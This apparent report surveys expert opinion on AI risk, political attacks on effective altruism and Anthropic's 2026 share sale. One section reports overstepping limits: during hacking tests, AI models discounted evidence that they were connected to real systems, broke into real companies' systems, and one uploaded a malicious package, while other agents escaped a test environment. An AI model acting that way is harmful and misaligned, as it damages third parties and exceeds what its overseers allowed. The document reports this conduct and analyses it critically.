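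Researchers are less united on whether AI that improves AI would lead to explosive progress, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier AI companies, who disagreed on this question.

### Whether people worry because they know the arguments

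Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined whether researchers who dismiss AI risk know the arguments for it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. An AI safety fellowship in Cambridge paid for the study.

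Many respondents didn't know the field's basic terms. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

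Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. A critic could reply that people pick up both the vocabulary and the worry by joining the community. People who are already worried may also read more. A correlation can't distinguish these explanations, and this one, −0.23, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, most recruited through the fellowship, who were the most familiar with the terms and the least likely to call the risks overstated. They may account for much of the correlation.

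The study also included an experiment that bears more directly on style. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four texts:

- a summary of the case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell
- a well-known warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction

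If vivid writing persuades people by itself, Aschenbrenner's readers should have become more worried than people who read the news article. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the differences were too small to be reliable. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Because it used short passages, it also couldn't test what happens to someone who reads such material for years among friends who admire it.

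Despite these disagreements, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. Researchers can hold both views, though newspaper reports of what "AI experts" believe often give only one.

### Surveys of people who are already worried

In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered a survey about the risks they work on. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the median year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033.

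One critic complained that organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, given them essays by its leading figures, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for such people, but thought the essays had less influence than the critic implied.

On average, the respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on their best-known cause, the danger of AI itself taking over. But 43 of the 59 wanted to spend more on the danger of people using AI to seize power. The critic pointed out that some of the recommended essays had argued for this, so they may have influenced the answers.

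The effect of selection is even clearer in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of people who came to an event on AI risk at Harvard. Before it began, they gave an average probability of 50.5% that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%.

| Who answered | How they came to take part | What they estimated | Median |
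|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The institute recruited them for their forecasting record | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | They volunteered, and 42% had been to an EA meetup | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | They were the 15% who replied | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | They had a place at a meeting on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
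| Harvard audience | They chose to attend an event on AI risk | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 40–60% |

The medians are not strictly comparable because the questions differ, but people who choose to spend an evening or a career on AI risk give much higher numbers than AI researchers in general. This could be because people who are already worried are more likely to join, or because members influence one another. Either way, a journalist who quotes the summit's 25% as the view of "AI experts" misleads readers.

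### How AI systems have behaved

We can learn little from opinions and test scores about whether AI systems will act against their makers' wishes. Until recently, much of the evidence came from staged tests, and Christopher Summerfield's team criticised the design of those tests in 2025. In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real companies' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their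 surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, and OpenAI disclosed a similar escape.

These incidents confirm a fairly modest prediction that Amodei, Olah and colleagues made in 2016. They warned that an AI pursuing one result may do damage along the way, and gave the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. The incidents also support Muehlhauser's expectation that companies would build agents as well as tools. They are weaker evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI will want things its makers never intended, since these models went too far in pursuing the tasks they had been given. Anthropic's four cases don't show an AI hiding its aims or gathering power for itself.

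Developers had wanted the models to notice evidence that the systems were real, but the models had such evidence and carried on, though a sceptic can fairly say that people made the first mistake by connecting the test to the internet. Nobody's style of argument can explain these events, though it may affect how people interpret them. Three of the companies involved compete with Anthropic, and two of those, Meta and Google, are far from effective altruist institutions.

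In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR thought Anthropic was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. Its judgement relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

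This makes the underestimates of AI progress more important. If today's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, they will become less safe as they improve unless safeguards improve too, and both groups in the tournament expected slower improvement than occurred. METR is part of the AI safety field, so its judgement is not independent of the community's assumptions. But it agreed that current risk was low, and reviewers rewarded only for raising alarm would be unlikely to do that.

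None of this tests the prediction of extinction. Most participants in the 2022 tournament, including those most worried about the long term, thought extinction by 2030 was very unlikely. Humanity's survival so far favours neither side, because nearly everyone expected it.

### The critics' record

Critics who warn against confident forecasts have often made few of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay on extinction probabilities gave reasons to distrust other people's numbers, and later events can't show whether that argument was right. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, however, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are specific enough for researchers to test.

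In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. Their views on capabilities are therefore no longer far from those of the forecasters they criticise. They still disagree about consequences, because they expect the pace of change to depend mainly on how fast people and organisations adapt.

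The evidence on that claim is mixed so far. AI companies' revenue grew faster than even AI 2027 predicted, so customers have been quick to pay for the technology. But a company can buy AI long before it reorganises its work around it, and the three critics are referring to that slower reorganisation. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers people can check and on open-ended tasks. The successes in mathematics fit this description, since a proof is easier to check than a business plan or a policy.

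Other sceptics made claims about AI capabilities that now look too cautious. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI, defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. Some of them may have meant that other problems were more urgent, and test scores can't refute that judgement about priorities.

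Hanson's forecast has held up better than most. He expected AI to advance through many competing firms, and in late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the frontier, with Chinese developers some months behind. He also forecast what would happen once AI could do most AI research by itself, and that part is still unresolved.

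## Effective altruism as a political target, October 2025 to December 2026

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as President Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company bends its industry's rules to suit itself. Senator Cruz had made a similar complaint in 2024, when a Democrat was president. Over the year after Sacks's post, other officials extended his complaint about Anthropic to effective altruism as a whole.

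### Sacks and the "doomers"

In November Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by the "Doomer Industrial Complex", his name for a network of effective altruist billionaires. By the following April, super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) were calling the whole AI safety community "doomers" and saying it wanted rules that would favour Anthropic. The super PACs' backers included Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

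To support that charge, a critic has to name a rule that would cost Anthropic's rivals more than it costs Anthropic. A requirement to test powerful models for dangerous abilities might cost them slightly more, because a company that already runs such tests would spend less to comply. But the requirement would also apply to Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI can afford the tests too.

### Who pays for AI journalism

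The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters, mostly beginners, while they spend several months covering AI for outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and The Guardian. It has received about $26 million since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*.

*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI had complained to NBC News about a story by one of these fellows. The story described OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised the company, including the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. OpenAI objected to the story's funding, not its content, and NBC added a disclosure. This part of OpenAI's complaint was fair, because readers should have had that information from the start.

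Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, replied that it "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Coefficient Giving said it played no part in coverage decisions. Both replies address the charge that donors dictate stories, but donors can also affect the news by paying for coverage of one subject and not another. NBC announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived.

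The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most common subjects. Showing a slant would require comparing these articles with those of other reporters who cover AI for the same outlets. Many of the fellows' stories were also about self-harm encouraged by chatbots, deepfakes, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use. Gebru and Bender had argued that fear of extinction draws attention away from such harms, but effective altruist money was paying for reporting on them.

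In May 2026 the New York Post claimed that a "cult-like" movement had embedded 80 journalists in major newsrooms. Tarbell took 7 fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so the 80 must include many people outside those two classes, and accepting a fellowship does not make a reporter an effective altruist. *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*, a blogger's line-by-line reply, accepts that effective altruists fund journalists but points out that this was already public. It also corrects several errors, including the Post's claim that effective altruists consider foreign aid inefficient, when they had been among the loudest opponents of Trump's cuts to it. One commenter who gives to the movement's charities agreed that the article was terrible but still found parts of the movement cult-like, especially its defensiveness about criticism.

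Tani credited the fellows with scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters whose funders have a view on the subject. He asked an expert on the ethics of nonprofit journalism for an opinion, but the expert declined, citing ties to one of the organisations involved.

Tarbell has since expanded, pledging to spend $10 million on journalism by the end of 2027, as Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. The first grant was $480,000 for an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. Both are well-known technology journalists, so the question of influence no longer concerns only beginners.

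### Before the September campaign

The first attack on effective altruism by a cabinet member came out of a contract dispute. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and accused it of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to strong-arm the military. Forlini quotes this alongside the September attacks on effective altruism, but Hegseth wrote it months earlier. His explanation was hostile, and it wasn't needed to account for the refusal, since many civil liberties groups with no interest in effective altruism also oppose mass surveillance.

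Meanwhile the administration was becoming more cautious about AI. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models for testing, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes. The department's testing body was called the AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it in 2025.

Some conservatives wanted AI rules too. Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, leads Humans First, which published a letter calling for careful regulation. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether she was "the witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Sacks called the group an effective altruist front. The word "unwitting" makes the charge very hard to answer, because it could be true even if Kremer sincerely denied it. Evidence about who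 founded and funded the group could still settle its origins, but it would not show whether conservatives had their own reasons to join.

Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (9 July 2026) reported on a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The plan's proponents wanted the major powers to agree to a slowdown that the United States and China could verify.

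Twelve days later, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed an incident. Wang (2026) reports in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published by the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and gained access to real systems. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, cited the incident when he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill the same day. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development.

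Jacob Coxon, a researcher, then resigned from Anthropic, and his Twitter thread set off much wider alarm in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development. They run competing companies, and Musk and Altman were long-standing opponents, so effective altruism is a poor explanation for their agreement.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

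The administration responded in mid-September. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary in charge of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, attributes the attacks to the administration's fear that safety rules would let China overtake the United States. Forlini adds that officials worried that the stock market depended heavily on AI companies.

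The same week, Fox News published Mizell (2026), *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, treats the posts as an administration campaign to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, connects the administration's own ideas on AI with the network around All-In, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts with other technology investors.

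A memo then began to circulate in the White House. A Trump political adviser who did not work there wrote it, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), though news reports have called it a White House memo. The memo says that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and "future hypothetical people over the living".

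These phrases distort views that many effective altruists hold. They usually give a foreigner's life the same weight as a citizen's, and send money abroad because it saves more lives there. Some fund work on shrimp because a small sum can affect a very large number of animals, but that does not mean they would save a shrimp before a child. The line about future people is more accurate, since Bostrom's arithmetic does let tiny effects on the far future outweigh large benefits now. But many effective altruists reject that arithmetic, and people can also fear AI because it might harm those already alive.

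The memo names Amodei among those who "built the network". He was involved early, working out the mathematics of uncertain charity estimates for GiveWell in 2011, but he says he is not a member. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, also rejects the label, although she is married to Holden Karnofsky. The memo also lists abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without directly tying them to Amodei. It reads as an attempt to make him unpopular before the midterm elections. Whether he is right about AI is a separate question, and the July incident had given the administration good reason to ask it.

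### The Stanford Review's network argument

Wang's late-October article makes the most detailed case that effective altruists planned the summer's events. Wang claims there was "a premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown by exploiting the Hugging Face incident, the open letter and Coxon's resignation. The table separates the article's documented claims from its inferences and from guilt by association, which treats a person's contacts as proof of what that person did.

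| Link in the argument | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter | Documented | The letter says so |
| Encode AI takes money from funders close to effective altruism | Documented | Encode AI names its supporters |
| Anthropic's political donations help to explain Lieu's and Obernolte's bills | Inferred | Campaign records show the donations but not their effect |
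| Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight, has an EA Forum account and spoke at EA Global in 2016 | Guilt by association | This shows that he knows the movement, not that it directed the letter |
| Hedley worked at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund | Guilt by association | The fund closed in 2022, and he worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025 |
| Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which Coefficient Giving mostly funds | Guilt by association | The link says nothing about who wrote or paid for the letter |
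| Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, worked at an institute whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist | Guilt by association | An employer's beliefs are not evidence of an employee's plans |
| Adler gave to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds | Guilt by association | Two donors to one committee need never have spoken |
| Effective altruists planned to exploit the summer's events | Inferred | Shared funders and careers do not reveal a plan |

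The documented links show that organisations with effective altruist ties helped with the letter, which matters to readers who took it for a spontaneous protest. But Hedley and Adler had both worked at OpenAI, so they had an obvious reason to care when its agents escaped, and the 1,300 people who signed made their own decisions.

An investigator who looks for enough kinds of ties will nearly always find one. Suppose a person in AI safety who has no part in any plan has a 20% chance of having each of ten ties, such as a forum account, a past employer or a shared donor. If the ties are independent, 89% of such people will have at least one. The ties would be informative only if people who helped with the letter had many more of them than others in the field who did not.

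Better evidence of coordination would be a message from before 21 July about how to exploit an incident, a grant that required its recipient to support the letter, or instructions to signatories about what to say in public. Drafts of the letter would also help. The letter gathered 1,300 signatures within a week of the disclosure, which suggests somebody may have prepared, but the plan reported on 9 July shows that people were already campaigning openly for a slowdown. Having a proposal ready when events make it popular is ordinary politics. It would be deceptive only if the organisers had hidden their role, but the letter named them.

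Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November, has evidence closer to what Wang needed. It reports that more than 80 influencers were probably paid to promote the same pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most posts carried no disclosure, but one was labelled an advertisement and named an industry-backed group. Model Republic comes from a watchdog that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, so it is not a neutral source, and most of the payments are inferred. Still, the shared links are direct evidence of what the influencers did, unlike information about a former employer's donors.

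*The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, a right-wing essay, is more careful than Wang about this distinction. It treats effective altruist funding as documented but admits that its case about opposition to data centres rests on "motive plus mechanism". It also complains that one view repeated through several outlets can seem like independent agreement. That is a good reason to give less weight to endorsements from groups that share a funder, whether or not anyone coordinated them.

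### Criticism from the left

Left-wing critics stayed hostile to the movement even after Trump attacked it. When Anthropic resisted the Pentagon, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 told its newsletter readers not to glorify the company, citing its ties to effective altruists. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, again called the movement a dangerous cult and, like the memo, placed Amodei among its earliest members.

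Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, was more cautious in his article there, *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. He noted that Coxon had spent formative years among London's rationalists. He called the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas", and said it gave him pause that so many people who fear AI believe them. But he did not dismiss their fears on that basis, writing that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine" (ERL is his abbreviation for the three).

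*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in The New Republic, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. The argument fits the movement's own donors better than Silicon Valley as a whole. Earning to give offers a moral reason to become very rich, as Bankman-Fried's career showed, but no reason to keep the money. By 2026, some of the richest people in technology were paying for campaigns against the movement.

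Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, argues that in AI policy a small social circle in the Bay Area attracts the money, while experienced safety specialists lose their jobs and the public's worries about work, scams and data centres get less attention. Greenwood compares this to an imagined United States that ignored aviation experts when consumer drones arrived. It pays young graduates to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people, while real drones keep hitting passenger jets.

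The comparison to dogs growing thumbs is funny but unfair in one respect, because AI agents had broken into real companies two months earlier. Greenwood's point about expertise is stronger. People who investigate plane crashes or secure computer networks know a great deal about containing failures, and a field that recruits mainly through its own forums may miss them. Checking this would require finding out who works at government testing bodies and safety groups, and which applicants they rejected.

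| Question | Trump administration and its allies | Critics on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the movement neglect? | American citizens and families | Workers and people whom AI already harms |
| Is AI dangerous? | Trump calls fears of a takeover a hoax | Present harms are serious; many doubt the extinction scenarios |
| How does it serve companies? | It seeks rules that favour Anthropic | It lets AI companies help to write their own rules |
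| What should government do? | Avoid rules that slow the industry | Regulate the industry through ordinary experts and institutions |

The two sides agree most about the companies' self-interest. Sacks's "regulatory capture" and Greenwood's "regulatory cartel" both describe companies using fear of catastrophe to gain control over the rules. This agreement between political opponents is weaker evidence than it would be if they had investigated separately, because both rely mostly on the same public ties between Anthropic and the movement. A critic on the left would respond to attempted capture with stricter rules written by independent officials, while Sacks would respond with fewer rules for companies to capture.

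### The movement's replies

Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on helping distant strangers inspired many effective altruists, answered the administration in October. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) writes that donors have sent $1.4 billion to charities through GiveWell, which expects the money to save more than 340,000 lives, and he contrasts this with Trump's cuts to foreign aid. This is a good answer to the charge that the movement does nothing for living people, though the 340,000 figure is a forecast from GiveWell's own models.

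Singer also argues that the movement was right to warn, a decade ago, that AI might not follow instructions. The incidents of 2026 support that claim but not a prediction of extinction, and Singer says he is not a "doomer". His remark that Trump is unpopular is a much weaker argument, because an unpopular president can still be right about AI.

Singer cites The Economist, which that month called the movement "this century's biggest idea" on its cover and reported that most people familiar with the movement's principles support it. That result is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Earlier surveys found that only a few per cent of Americans knew what effective altruism was, and people who chose to learn about a charity movement may like it more than others would.

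In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" that people misread them. He added that AI now gets the most emphasis, but global health still receives much more money. Two weeks later, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argued that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Robinson's comparison doesn't rebut this, because global health can still receive more than AI while a growing share of the total goes to the movement's own organisations.

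Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a leader makes a centrally directed plot less likely, but it also means nobody is accountable for the movement as a whole, which is much of what Cremer and Wenar had complained about.

### Whether the attacks changed public opinion

Forlini and Nolan wrote on 23 September that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began. They cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Singer cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about how fast AI is developing. So the campaign did not persuade most people that the danger was a hoax.

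These polls can't show that the attacks backfired, because their questions differ and measuring a change in opinion requires asking the same question before and after. Even with identical questions, two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by about four percentage points through chance alone. News of AI agents breaking into companies reached the public in the same weeks and would probably have increased concern whatever the administration said. A pollster could isolate the effect of the Department of War's post by showing it to a random half of respondents and comparing their answers with the rest.

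Forlini and Nolan also reported a fear that the attacks would end bipartisan agreement on AI rules. The next day, Curi and Caputo still described AI safety as a bipartisan concern, but the campaign was then only about ten days old.

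## Anthropic's wealth and the movement's ties to the AI industry, 2026

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.76 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). In its prospectus, the company warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its founders have promised to give away most of their shares, and effective altruists expect some of that money to reach their causes.

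Critics see a conflict of interest because a movement that warns about AI now gains when an AI company does well. It may therefore criticize that company less or avoid asking for rules that would reduce its value. The conflict matters even if nobody acts on it, because outsiders can't tell whether anyone has. For the same reason, a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case even if she would have ruled fairly.

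### How the ties formed

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) traces the movement's ties to the AI industry back to DeepMind. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, donated to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn also invested early.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let outsiders see the conflict of interest, but as a member of OpenAI's board, Karnofsky still helped to oversee an organisation that employed his future brother-in-law.

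The Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it believed OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and Moskovitz took part. Karnofsky then left OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest. FTX later invested $500 million in Anthropic, and its bankruptcy estate has since sold the stake.

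Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board and is meant to hold the company to its mission. The first trustees included Jason Matheny of RAND, who left within months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a former employee doubted that the trust "has any meaningful power".

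Dario Amodei "now denies any link" to effective altruism, eNCA reports, while Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". The denial is hard to reconcile with this history, but Torres's description doesn't fit the present company well either. According to Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and its largest private investors reportedly include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Financial Times found that just over 60 current and former employees had signed Giving What We Can's 10% pledge, according to Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*. That is equivalent to about 1% of the current workforce, though many people who share the movement's ideas never sign a pledge.

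### What the movement's funders give now

Jacob Davis, using a public database of effective altruist grants, writes in Jacobin that Coefficient Giving made roughly $840 million of grants in 2025. By Davis's count, nearly $490 million (58%) went to "long-term and existential risk", mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development.

Such totals depend on how grants are classified. Transformer counted only $205 million for Coefficient Giving's work on advanced AI since January 2024, so the two counts must cover different grants. A 2026 Pirate Wires essay hostile to effective altruism says six grant-makers close to the movement gave $1.25 billion in 2025. Gizmodo reports that the Financial Times put Giving What We Can's donations at about $2 billion that year, up from $1.2 billion in 2024.

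Coefficient Giving has since promised far more for global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, lists commitments of $1 billion for 2026, $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core work in 2027, and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. Reid explains that Moskovitz and Tuna want to spend faster, and that Coefficient Giving expects many more donors soon and wants charities to be ready for them.

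Coefficient Giving's planned spending on AI is harder to total. Its plans include a $160 million commitment to a group called Resolution, which Pirate Wires describes as Coefficient Giving's largest AI research grant, and *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious new safety organisations. Neither the commitment nor the call gives a yearly budget to compare with the one for health.

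### What may come from the flotation

Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company also matches employees' donations. Three widely quoted estimates of what this will produce measure different things:

- Pirate Wires (2026) estimated in August that AI companies' flotations would release "well over $100 billion" in shares pledged to charity. This is a total, which donors could spend over many years.
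- Analysts cited by Wired expected an extra $15 billion of giving a year from Anthropic alone, Gizmodo reports.
- Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected about $40 billion a year from AI wealth in general if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

The table gives rough estimates of the total pledged and the amount spent each year, and shows how much both depend on the share price. For illustration only, it assumes that the founders together own 10% of Anthropic and that donors spend a tenth of the pledged money each year.

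| Value of Anthropic | Founders' pledge | Company's pledge | Giving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $24 billion | $15 billion | $3.9 billion |
| $1 trillion | $80 billion | $50 billion | $13 billion |
| $1.76 trillion | $141 billion | $88 billion | $23 billion |

The first row represents an 80% fall from the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic sold its shares, which is less far-fetched than it looks. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people in the field how likely such a crash was within two years, and one respondent passed on an AI model's estimate of 10%. The price has already moved a great deal. Nolan reported on 28 November that Anthropic's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion, but Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45% above their offer price.

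None of the three estimates is a forecast of what effective altruist causes will receive. A quarter of Berger's $40 billion would be $10 billion a year, eight times what the six grant-makers gave in 2025, while 5% would be $2 billion. Nobody yet knows what share these causes will get, since founders can support hospitals or universities and still keep their pledges.

### Davis on money that stays among members

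Davis argues that effective altruism's spending now mostly maintains an "insular subculture" around the technology industry. AI safety funding pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships, whose staff often come from the movement. Jacobin, a socialist magazine funded largely by subscriptions, opposes rule by the rich on principle but has no obvious financial stake in this dispute.

Davis also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests for choosing a cause. Davis considers the problem intractable because nobody has a reliable plan for making advanced AI safe, and thinks a field that contains a $1.5 trillion company can hardly be neglected. The first point is reasonable, though donors often pay for research because no plan exists. The second confuses investment in AI products with spending on safety. Anthropic's value reflects what investors think its products will earn, just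 as an oil company's value reflects expected profits and is a poor measure of how many people are working to prevent spills. Davis is more convincing in noting that safety research can make products better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide an AI's training, began partly as safety research and helped make chatbots useful enough to sell.

Davis would have to trace the grants to their recipients to show that the money circulates among members. Most cancer research money also goes to cancer researchers, who attend one another's conferences. But outsiders can check cancer research against survival rates, whereas AI safety has few measures of success that its own specialists did not design.

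Coefficient Giving's health commitments are the best evidence against Davis. They average $1.5 billion a year, ten times Davis's figure for 2025, and most of the people who benefit have no connection with effective altruism. A recent grant of $62.6 million is paying for more than 16 million mosquito nets in Nigeria. Reid's announcement came a week after Davis's article, but Coefficient Giving had already raised its 2026 commitment to $1 billion in July. Much of the money has not yet been granted, since Coefficient Giving had made only $373.4 million of its 2026 grants by 30 November. If spending on AI grows as fast, the proportions Davis complains about will stay the same.

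Profits from AI may also pay for malaria nets directly. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says that the foundation will receive some of the future value of those investments. The commitment is a good answer to the claim that AI wealth helps only people in AI, but it also gives a malaria charity a financial interest in AI companies' success.

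Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, argues that promises to give away billions don't excuse reckless ways of making them. An effective altruist can take this objection seriously on expected-value grounds. At the roughly $4,100 per life implied by GiveWell's own forecast, donating $4.5 billion would save about 1.1 million people. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of extinction by 0.014 percentage points would kill as many in expectation. So whether the trade is worthwhile depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic makes an AI catastrophe more or less likely.

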